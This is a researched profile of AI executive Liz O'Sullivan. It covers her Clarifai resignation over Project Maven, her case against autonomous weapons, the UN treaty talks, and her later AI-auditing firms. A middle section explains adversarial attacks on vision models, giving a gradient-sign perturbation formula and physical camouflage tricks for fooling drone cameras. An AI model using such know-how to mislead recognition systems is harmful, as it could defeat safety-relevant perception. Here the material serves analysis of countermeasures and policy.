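# Liz O'Sullivan on autonomous weapons, AI accountability and responsible AI startups

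## Who is Liz O'Sullivan, and why did O'Sullivan leave Clarifai?

Liz O'Sullivan is an American AI executive and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. She became known in 2019 for resigning from Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, because its chief executive would not rule out work on such weapons. Since then she has worked mostly at companies that sell ways to check and restrict AI systems.

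O'Sullivan earned a philosophy degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2012. Her interest in ethics dates from that degree, according to her member profile at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want limits on military robots. She joined Clarifai in early 2017 and left in January 2019. She then became technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an anti-surveillance non-profit, and co-founded Arthur, whose software monitors AI models in use. By September 2021, when the journalist Julia Angwin (2021) interviewed her, she was chief executive of Parity, which sold tools for managing the risks of algorithms. Her later roles were at Vera, whose software filters the inputs and outputs of AI models, and on the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the US president.

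Her job title at Clarifai varies between profiles. ICRAC lists her as "head of image annotations", UNC Alumni as "director of customer solutions", and the Nobel Women's Initiative, a peace organisation, as "head of data operations". The last is the best supported, because O'Sullivan told Angwin that her team collected images, sent them to annotators around the world for labelling, and trained models on the labelled images. She also explained the product to customers, according to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a 2019 NPR report, so the customer title may belong to an earlier stage of the same job.

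### Clarifai, Project Maven and the loop

Matt Zeiler founded Clarifai, a computer vision company, in 2013. Its software identifies objects, people or scenes in images. Customers used it to find obscene pictures on web forums, sort goods in online shops and spot signs of disease in medical images. Most of the contracts were small, and sales were slow in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* (2018).

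That summer the Defense Department hired Clarifai for Project Maven, a programme it had set up in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, first in the campaign against ISIS. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) described software that picked out things like people and vehicles, so that analysts had less video to watch. The Pentagon allocated $16 million to Maven in fiscal 2018. Amy Liu, a Clarifai employee on the project, put the company's share at $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not comment on the figure, but three people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it was significantly larger than any of the company's commercial deals.

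Maven in this form was not an autonomous weapon. A 2015 open letter signed by AI researchers, reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015), defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The definition included armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. When software marks a truck in a video frame, a person still decides whether to fire. O'Sullivan worried about the next step, a drone that chose its own targets. She told UNC Alumni that such a drone would need this same ability to locate objects, and that no regulation stopped anyone from using it that way.

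Much of the argument depends on whether a person is *in* the loop, approving each attack, or *on* the loop, supervising a weapon that selects and strikes targets itself and intervening if necessary. O'Sullivan explained the difference in *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), her essay for the American Civil Liberties Union. Her example of a fully autonomous weapon already in service was the Israeli Harop drone, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. In 2021 she blurred the two terms when she told Angwin that anti-missile systems have a human in the loop because somebody is always watching them, which describes a person on the loop.

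### The closed room

Three people told Bloomberg that, a few years before Maven, Clarifai's staff had discussed two awkward kinds of customer, pornographers and the military, and the company had decided to avoid both. Zeiler agreed that the discussions happened but said he had never ruled out military work. Some employees resented that he took the Maven contract without reopening the discussion.

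Secrecy made it worse. About ten people worked on the project, at first in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. O'Sullivan told Angwin that the room had surveillance cameras in the ceiling, that the team's laptops had spyware on them, and that the team stopped coming to lunch with everyone else. Accounts differ on how much the team knew. Zeiler told NPR that he briefed them all before anyone wrote any code. Three former employees told Bloomberg that he did not fully explain the project at first, even to those working on it, and a member of the team told NPR that many in the room were unclear about what the technology was for.

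The team learned the project's name from an email that mentioned Project Maven. Colleagues found the programme's website and began to discuss it openly. They found military assurances that humans would always control such machines, but also military papers about experiments with autonomy. The military's policy was looser than these assurances. It required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not require a human to approve each attack. In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan overstates the policy as requiring a human in the loop on every kill decision, though she adds that it had a loophole.

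In June 2018 Liu complained to the Defense Department that Clarifai had suffered a security breach, which Zeiler denied, and then told *Wired* about the company's part in Maven. Zeiler replied in public the next day. (The Nobel Women's Initiative has O'Sullivan starting to wonder about the room in late 2018. That must be too late, since she had read Zeiler's reply that summer.)

### Zeiler's case

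In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (13 June 2018), Zeiler wrote that the goal was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He said Maven used the same product any developer could get, and that the work would also serve disaster response and search and rescue. Two employees had asked to leave the project, and the company had moved them. The following year he told NPR that countries like China were already working on autonomous weapons and that the US needed to catch up. He argued that better recognition would spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, and that in many cases the target would be a weapons cache or a bridge with nobody near it.

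Zeiler also had commercial reasons. He told Bloomberg that he saw Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department and that government work could grow faster than the commercial side. Clarifai opened a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, to pursue government work. Its head, Sean Alger, said of the protests at Google, which also worked on Maven, that his own chances improved if a large competitor wanted to leave the market.

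Zeiler gave no figures for the claim about accuracy, so it is hard to assess. The point about the ordinary product is sound, but it supports O'Sullivan's case at least as much as his. If the military can use the same software as an online shop, the people who build it cannot tell from the product what it will be used for. Only a rule about customers and uses could settle that, and O'Sullivan went on to ask for more or less that kind of rule.

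### The letter and the resignation

O'Sullivan had been nominated to work with Clarifai's board on ethics oversight, and she spent some months trying to limit who could buy the company's face recognition and which Defense Department projects it would take. A conversation with a friend had convinced her that crude autonomous weapons were possible with existing technology. By the end of the year she had concluded that she could not change the company's direction from inside.

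On the night of 16 January 2019, she sent Zeiler a three-page letter and copied the whole staff. AP (2019) reported that she wrote it on behalf of a group of employees. She asked whether Clarifai's technology would go into weapons, whether management would tell staff who was buying it, and whether anyone would vet how buyers used it. She also asked whether a private company could even know if its aerial object recognition would end up in drones that could kill without a human in the loop. She wanted a commitment to a series of ethical measures, and she wanted Zeiler to sign a pledge against autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI.

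About a week later, Zeiler held a company-wide meeting. O'Sullivan wrote in the ACLU essay that he said he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government". She gave NPR a milder version, in which he said the technology was likely to end up in weapons, including autonomous ones. Zeiler's own comments to NPR are closer to the milder version. He said Clarifai would not build missiles, but said of its technology, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons." Predicting that customers will use the technology in weapons is not quite the same as being willing to sell it to them for that purpose, but either position amounted to refusing the promise O'Sullivan had asked for, and she quit the next day.

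*The New York Times* reported the story on 1 March, and the ACLU published O'Sullivan's essay on 6 March. In the essay she went further than the letter had, refusing to work for any company that took part in Maven at all or otherwise gave the Pentagon research with both civilian and military uses. The pledge covered only lethal autonomous weapons, so on a plain reading Clarifai could have signed it and kept labelling drone footage.

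The essay also gets the history of the pledge wrong. O'Sullivan dated it to 2014 and wrote that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had led thousands of researchers in promising never to contribute to such weapons. In her Nobel Women's Initiative interview, she gave the year as 2012. She seems to have merged two documents. Hawking and Musk both signed the open letter of 28 July 2015, along with some 20,000 others, about 3,000 of them AI and robotics researchers. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but made no promise about their own work. That promise came three years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signatories undertake to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced it that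 July, over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Musk. Hawking had died in March. The mistake does little harm to O'Sullivan's case, because the pledge she put to Zeiler existed and many AI companies had signed it six months earlier.

### What such resignations achieve

The 2018 employee protest at Google is the usual example of one that worked. Gizmodo (2018) reported that May that nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Maven and about a dozen had resigned. Google was still defending the contract then, but by mid-June it had said it would not renew it. Nobody can say how much the resignations contributed, because the petition was so much larger and outsiders were also pressing the company. ICRAC, for example, had published an *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, in which academics asked Google to drop Maven and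 commit to not weaponising its technology.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked in defence and intelligence, won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026, the system that grew out of Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

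Google also reversed its position. After the protest, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the same day that more than 600 employees objected, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, had signed the 2018 pledge. The contract includes a statement that the models should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) said that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that layoffs had since weakened employees and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing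 lists they had used to organise. Google may still keep some limits on military work, as The Next Web reported that it pulled out of a drone-swarm programme after an ethics review.

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI cannot have caused the company to renegotiate its Pentagon deal, because the renegotiation had already begun. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, which had refused to lift its ban on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement a day later (Levy, 2026, *Leader of Open AI hardware department resigns*). By 3 March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was amending the deal, which he called "opportunistic and sloppy" (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Kalinowski, who resigned after that, ran hardware and operations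 within the robotics division; OpenAI corrected reports that she was head of robotics (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*). Staff dissent and customer anger are likelier causes of the renegotiation. People removed the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate the day after OpenAI announced the deal.

Kalinowski's objection was also narrower than O'Sullivan's. In posts quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she accepted that AI has a role in national security but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had not received enough deliberation. OpenAI responded that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

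Clarifai continued its military work after O'Sullivan left. A year after her essay, it announced an Air Force grant for detecting defects in aircraft (Clarifai, 2020). *Clarifai Signs Agreement for Large-scale Data Labeling* (Defense Advancement, 2021) reports a later agreement with the Army to label infrared and other sensor images. The company then won a contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory to label objects in full-motion video automatically (Clarifai, 2025), which is very close to the original Maven work. In March 2026 the same laboratory awarded it another $1.25 million for imagery intelligence, under a purchase order listed in *FA864926P0013* (HigherGov, 2026). None of these descriptions mentions weapons that choose their own targets, and none suggests that Clarifai lost defence work because O'Sullivan resigned.

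One of the employees who left Google in 2018 gave Gizmodo what may be the best explanation for the difference. The employee said that Google was not some little machine-learning startup trying to find clients, and that its reputation was reason enough to stay out. Clarifai was such a startup, with about a hundred staff, and it hoped to grow by working for the Pentagon.

O'Sullivan judged her exit by whether it got people talking, not by its effect on Clarifai's contracts. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that she was ready to risk everything "just to get people to talk about this issue" and thought there was a good chance she would never work in technology again. By that measure she did well. Her resignation brought her national press coverage, an invitation to speak at the United Nations, membership of ICRAC, and a role in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 130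 groups in 60 countries. The Campaign wants a UN treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over lethal force, so that people rather than machines decide when to use it. Its policy and disarmament experts took her to meet diplomats so that someone who had trained these models could explain how they work and how they fail.

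## What is O'Sullivan's case against autonomous weapons, and how well does it hold?

O'Sullivan made her fullest case against autonomous weapons in the 2019 ACLU essay. She gave six reasons: accidents, hacking, decisions nobody can explain, a lack of moral context, war at machine speed, and escalation. Some of these are complaints about how badly AI worked in 2019, and they weaken as it improves. Others would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone. She did not separate the two kinds, but they need different answers.

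### The six reasons

Recognition software will always make some mistakes, and in a weapon a mistaken identity can kill. O'Sullivan added that face recognition often fails more on people with darker skin, which would put them at higher risk. Of the six reasons, this one depends most on the state of the technology. Soldiers and drone pilots also make mistakes, so if a machine made fewer, the argument would favor using it.

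The point about moral context is also partly about performance. O'Sullivan wrote that the best software could look at a video and report that it had found a person, but could not tell whether the enemy had forced that person to help. Current models can also describe what someone in a picture is holding and doing, but her point about coercion has held up better, because coercion often leaves no visible sign. She also argued that a soldier can answer for a wrong decision and a machine cannot, and greater accuracy does not change that. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the same argument in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), where she called decisions on life and death by algorithm "not something that you can fix with better technology". Hinds added that the commander remains legally responsible. That only partly closes the accountability gap, since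 it is hard to blame a commander for something nobody could have foreseen.

O'Sullivan told Angwin that when people at Clarifai asked the developers why a model had mistaken a baby for a bicycle, no one could ever answer. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but investigators might still be unable to explain the rest.

The risk of hacking has little to do with accuracy. Any weapon that can receive commands, including a command to stop, gives an attacker a way in. Elsewhere in the essay, O'Sullivan imagines a drone that won't shut down. Together, these worries create a dilemma, because nobody can recall a weapon without a radio link, but an enemy may use that link to take it over. Remotely piloted drones have the same weakness. Laura Nolan argues in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* that autonomy makes it worse because nobody is directly controlling the weapon,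 so an attacker could change its behaviour without anyone noticing immediately.

Better AI would worsen the last two problems. O'Sullivan wrote that early experiments with swarms ended differently every time, no matter how the designers set up communication between the drones, and that people could only wait for the fight to finish and then try to understand it. A faster swarm would give its supervisor even less chance to intervene. Escalation is a risk because a government can decide to kill more easily when it does not have to risk its own soldiers, and a more reliable weapon makes that decision easier still. Remotely piloted drones already keep the pilot out of danger, though, so autonomy would extend an existing problem.

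O'Sullivan supported the point about escalation with a bad statistic. She cited S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* for the claim that soldiers fired over 70 percent of bullets in the Second World War without aiming to kill. Marshall actually claimed, in 1947, that only 15 to 25 percent of the soldiers in a battle fired at the enemy at all. Even that figure is doubtful, because the historian Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), found no sign that Marshall had systematically collected the data and concluded that the research was apparently invented. O'Sullivan's argument does not depend on the statistic, because governments worry about losing their own soldiers whether or not those soldiers shoot to kill.

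### Fooling the machines

Later in 2019, O'Sullivan heard American delegates in Geneva claim that AI-powered warfare could be safe and reliable. She replied in NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, which draws on her work at Clarifai. Each time the team there corrected a mistake by adding photos to the training data, a new and unexpected one appeared. A model can recognise only things similar to those in its training data, she wrote, and a change of light, weather or camera angle may be enough to make it fail. In a war, the enemy will look for such changes.

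An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that causes a model to make an error. In the simplest version, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction. The altered image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the original image, L is the model's error, ∇L is how that error changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the shift. The shift can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model may classify the image as a different object with high confidence.

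To fool an enemy drone's camera, an army has to put something into the scene that works from many distances and angles, because it can't edit the camera's pixels directly. This is harder than editing pixels, although researchers have done it with printed patches and stickers. O'Sullivan's own suggestions were cruder. She proposed hiding tanks under nets of reflective confetti, scattering purple AstroTurf where the software expects sand, and fixing pink inflatable porcupines to armoured vehicles. She based these ideas on chaff, the cloud of aluminium strips that hid aircraft from radar in the Second World War.

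She concluded from this that the US should research countermeasures instead of weapons, and support a ban strictly enforced by the UN. If cheap tricks defeat autonomous weapons, Russia and China gain less by building them, and a ban becomes easier to keep.

But the other side can learn these tricks too. O'Sullivan mentioned research suggesting that vision models recognise things by texture more than by shape. The best-known paper on this, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019), also showed that training on images with altered textures made a network rely more on shape and cope better with many distortions. A defender would therefore need new camouflage each time the attacker retrained. Patterned nets would also fail to divert weapons that home in on radar signals instead of using cameras, such as the Harop.

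Vision models have improved a great deal since 2019, which weakens O'Sullivan's complaint that they are brittle. But better results on ordinary images do not prove that the models would be reliable in combat, because an enemy will look for unusual images that fool them.

The NBC article also seems to conflict with her ACLU essay, which warned that millions of tiny robots could overwhelm a city in minutes and that people would have no way to defend themselves. If confetti can hide a platoon of tanks, such swarms ought to be beatable. Both claims may be true, but of different targets. An army can camouflage its vehicles, but the residents of a city cannot all disguise themselves, and an attacker who does not care whom the swarm kills hardly needs it to recognise anyone. If so, countermeasures would deter armies that try to hit the right target more than they would deter a government that wants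 to massacre civilians.

### The argument from jamming

O'Sullivan gave the military case for autonomy fairly. Suppose a drone pilot on another continent has found a terrorist who is about to attack, and the video feed drops for a few seconds. It may be too late to stop the attack when the feed returns. If the enemy is jamming the signal, the pilot can do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same reason for wanting autonomous weapons, which could operate where communications are poor or absent.

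None of her six reasons directly answers the argument that jamming makes full autonomy necessary. The Pentagon's system for classifying weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, provides a partial answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019), a weapon counts as having a human in the loop if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. That includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which need no further instructions after launch. A drone could therefore lose its link and still finish an attack that a person had approved. Jamming is an argument for full autonomy only when the weapon has to find a new target by itself.

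The best-known report of a weapon built to work without a data link comes from Libya. O'Sullivan told Angwin that the "first supposed use" of an autonomous mode was there, when Turkey deployed drones against retreating militia soldiers. Her source was probably a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel described a 2020 operation by forces of the Tripoli government, which Turkey supported, and named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among the weapons. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in that operation or had killed anybody. O'Sullivan was right to call the use "supposed", but she also said the case confirmed her fears about who would suffer most, which it is too uncertain to do.

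### What US policy allows

O'Sullivan wrongly claimed in her essay that US policy required a human in the loop for every kill decision. Directive 3000.09 also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can halt, and weapons that select and attack targets with no further human intervention. Some kinds needed approval from senior officials. The loophole O'Sullivan described was the procedure for getting that approval.

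By 2021 she had changed her account, telling Angwin that the prohibitions were "merely cosmetic" and that the US had kept the right to use whatever degree of autonomy it chose. This is more accurate, but it leaves out the conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes a requirement that weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. On paper, the Pentagon has to test for the kind of trick O'Sullivan proposed, though testers can only try the tricks they think of.

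The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without changing it much. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA. As of March 2026, US policy still did not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now plans a command for them, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

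### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that people already hit the wrong targets with drones, so machines could do better. The human record is poor, and keeping a person in control does not guarantee restraint. NPR reported a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and people still controlled those drones remotely.

O'Sullivan called the argument "faith-based" when Angwin put it to her. She had seen no evidence that computers were better than people at identifying human qualities, and she noted that drone images are often small and very low resolution. A fair test would compare people and machines on the same images under battlefield conditions. She cited no such test, and neither did Zeiler, Clarifai's chief executive, when he made the opposite claim.

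Her better reply was that even if machines were slightly more accurate, an army would send a thousand of them at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose human operators make 10 attacks and err 1% of the time. The expected number of errors is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If machines err only 0.5% of the time but make 1,000 attacks, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, which is fifty times as many.

This reply works only if autonomy leads to more attacks. If the army would have made all 1,000 attacks anyway, its human operators would have made 10 errors, and using machines would have prevented five of them. An increase in attacks is plausible, because an army that needs an operator for each drone can fly only as many drones as it has operators, but O'Sullivan did not show how large the increase would be. She could have added that a thousand copies of the same software share the same faults. One unfamiliar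 object might mislead them all at once, whereas a thousand pilots would be unlikely to make the same mistake simultaneously.

### The treaty O'Sullivan wanted

In 2021 O'Sullivan described the terms that campaigners wanted, some of which she called the bare minimum:

- People must keep meaningful control over the use of force in all contexts.
- Nobody may use autonomous weapons against people, or in inhabited areas.
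- Drones may not pick targets by face recognition, identity or ethnicity.
- Systems that shoot down incoming rockets stay legal, because they are stationary, closely supervised and limited in scale, and do not target individuals.

These terms are narrower than a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, which makes them more practical, but they leave some awkward cases. A Harop that attacks a radar station in a desert is neither aimed at a person nor in an inhabited area, so only the rule on human control could forbid it. Rocket defences often protect cities, so the exemption would have to override the rule on inhabited areas.

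Human control is the hardest term to define. People tend to trust what a computer suggests, and Nolan notes that investigators have cited overconfidence in the Patriot missile system as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. An operator who approves every target in a second or two is formally in the loop but has very little control. A treaty would have to specify how much time and information an operator needs.

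A treaty would also need a way to verify compliance. O'Sullivan told the Nobel Women's Initiative that it must be "auditable and enforceable", but auditing would be hard because a software update could remove a drone's need for a person's approval. In the essay she asked for autonomous weapons to be "banned to the same degree as biological ones". The comparison is discouraging because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining it.

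Rivals' programmes are a serious objection for the same reason. If the US gave up these weapons and could not tell whether Russia and China had done so, it would rely on countermeasures that may not last. Non-state groups are another problem, since some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, according to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty. She made the point to NPR. A treaty could still restrain armies and arms companies, but it could not keep the technology away from everyone.

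### Twelve years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. O'Sullivan told Angwin in 2021 that very little had happened. She named the United States, Russia, China, Australia and Israel as the main opponents and said India had recently joined them.

The CCW's expert group has since made some progress on definitions. In the draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text.

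Few governments openly opposed negotiations when the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on 29 October. In that vote, 163 countries backed a resolution calling on the CCW to start negotiations, and nine abstained. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China, Australia and India, which O'Sullivan had counted among the opponents, did not vote against it.

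The CCW works by consensus, so the majority had little influence at its review conference in November. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. on the last day the drafters had replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The new wording is a small step forward, because the previous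 mandate asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in a CCW document, United Nations, 2025).

O'Sullivan also told Angwin that the CCW had banned blinding lasers and cluster munitions. She was right about the lasers, which a 1995 protocol covers, but wrong about cluster munitions. States that could not get a ban through the CCW negotiated one outside it and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. That partly helps her case, because she said in the same interview that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was starting to consider routes outside the CCW, and the convention shows that such a route can produce a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons by the same route might make the weapons less respectable, as O'Sullivan hoped, but it would probably not bind the countries best able to build them.

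## How did O'Sullivan's companies try to hold AI systems to account?

At Clarifai, O'Sullivan's team was preparing data for a moderation model, which flags pictures a website may want to hide. The team sent images to annotators in India to rate like films, from G upwards. The annotators gave an X to fully clothed same-sex couples holding hands or kissing. Homosexuality was illegal in India at the time. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that cultural difference had been "a blind spot" in *Artificial Intelligence’s Past, Present, and Future*, an interview for the Harvard Political Review.

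A model trained on those labels would have flagged such couples wherever a customer used it. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault, because developers often test a model on images held back from the same labelled set, and those labels contained the same prejudice. Someone had to compare results for different kinds of couple or ask who had written the labels to find it. O'Sullivan's later companies sold both sorts of check, and eventually software that stops a bad answer before the user sees it.

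### Arthur: watching a model in use

Companies need monitoring like Arthur's because a model can stay the same while the people it is used to assess change. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that regularly checking whether the world has changed is the bare minimum for high-risk uses.

To detect changed data, a monitor compares recent inputs with those the developers used in training. One common measure, which lenders have used for decades, is the population stability index:

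PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a category's share of the training data and p is its share now. Suppose 50% of applicants in the training data were under 35, and 70% of current applicants are. The index is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. Zero means no change. By convention, analysts start to take notice at about 0.1 and treat anything over 0.25 as a large shift.

The index shows that the applicants have changed, but not that the decisions have got worse. Checking whether they have requires data on how each decision turned out, which may take years to get for a loan. A lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

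Unequal results are quicker to measure. Suppose a hiring tool selects 120 of 300 applicants from one group (40%) and 60 of 200 from another (30%). The second group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 30/40 = 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a threshold known as the four-fifths guideline. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

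Four more selections from the second group would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. The number of applicants matters too. If the tool had selected 12 of 30 and 6 of 20, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. A monitor that checks small groups every week will therefore raise many false alarms.

A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the model may be unfair or the groups may have applied with different qualifications. A monitor can compare only the groups it has data on, so it would have caught the Clarifai labels only if somebody had already marked which couples were same-sex.

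### Apple Card and the missing gender data

The Apple Card dispute centred on missing group data. According to Myers West of the AI Now Institute, the software engineer David Heinemeier Hansson complained in November 2019 that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a tenfold gap in his household. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status.

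That is a weak defence. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) calls it "fairness through unawareness" and explains that leaving gender out does not make a model unbiased, because other facts, such as where somebody shops, can stand in for gender. Linda Lacewell, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, also rejected the bank's defence when she opened an inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019).

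Her department nevertheless found no violation of fair-lending law after examining data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Riley (2021), in *Holy Algorithm*, saw the result that March as good for the card. In a TechCrunch article that August, *How the law got it wrong with Apple Card*, O'Sullivan argued instead that discrimination law had fallen behind research on measurable fairness, so a lender could be cleared under the law and still have a problem.

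Her argument is compatible with the regulator's finding, since a lender can comply with a law that is too weak. But Apple Card is an awkward example, because a few couples' credit limits cannot establish a pattern, and spouses who share their money may still have different credit histories. The research also doesn't provide a single measure of fairness for the law to adopt. If two groups repay at different rates, a lender generally cannot approve both at the same rate while holding every applicant to the same standard of predicted risk. O'Sullivan knew this, and told Aatresh and Hoffer that part of the work was deciding which definition of fairness was correct in each context.

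### Parity and the Beamery audit

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury founded Parity, and O'Sullivan became its chief executive in 2021. Its software compared ways of reducing a model's bias, to help a company find the fairest and most accurate version. Parity also audited other companies' systems. The best-documented audit is that of Beamery, a London company whose software recommends candidates for jobs.

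Beamery approached Parity, and on 1 November 2022 it announced that Parity's audit was complete (Beamery, 2022). O'Sullivan described the method in Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias*. The auditors began by asking whether AI could do the job at all. She said some potential clients had calculated all the right numbers for a system that was not possible or not appropriate to build with AI.

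The next step was to interview the people who built and used the system and the people it affected. The interviews covered how recruiters treated the system's recommendations, because some people trust machines too readily and others distrust them. "Simply saying that you have a human-in-the-loop is not sufficient", O'Sullivan said.

Only then did Parity examine the model. Its auditors:

- measured each input against protected groups, looking for data that could act as a proxy for race, gender, disability or age;
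- checked whether the training and test data represented the people the tool would judge;
- asked how the company had decided what counted as a right answer;
- looked at the predictions the live system made about real candidates.

The question about right answers could have exposed the Clarifai labels. This kind of audit can also catch problems that no ratio would show. O'Sullivan's example was COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. She told Aatresh and Hoffer that an auditor could probably find some metric on which it looked fair, but that its questionnaire asks things like whether a person has struggled to pay bills, and so treats poverty as a sign of criminality.

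Parity's findings at Beamery are much less clear than its methods. The announcement contains no impact ratios, list of faults or account of anything Beamery changed. Beamery offered customers a summary, and it has a web page with an audit summary to download, but the page does not name the auditor. *Explainable AI*, a Beamery sales brochure, says a third-party audit of the Talent Match model and its training and validation data confirmed that the company was "meeting the industry standards", but it names neither the auditor nor the standards. A job applicant could not judge from these statements whether the tool was fair.

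O'Sullivan warned that an audit is a snapshot and has to be repeated. Beamery committed to further audits by Parity, but by August 2024 it had chosen another firm, Warden AI, whose software connects to Beamery's platform and tests it continuously (Beamery, 2024). Warden reported no significant bias by sex or ethnicity. One of its tests changed a candidate's sex or ethnicity to see whether the decision changed. This can catch a model that uses sex or ethnicity directly, but it can miss one that uses proxies for them, because changing a field that the model never reads cannot change the result.

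### New York's audit law

Beamery presented the Parity audit as a way to help customers comply with New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must get an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

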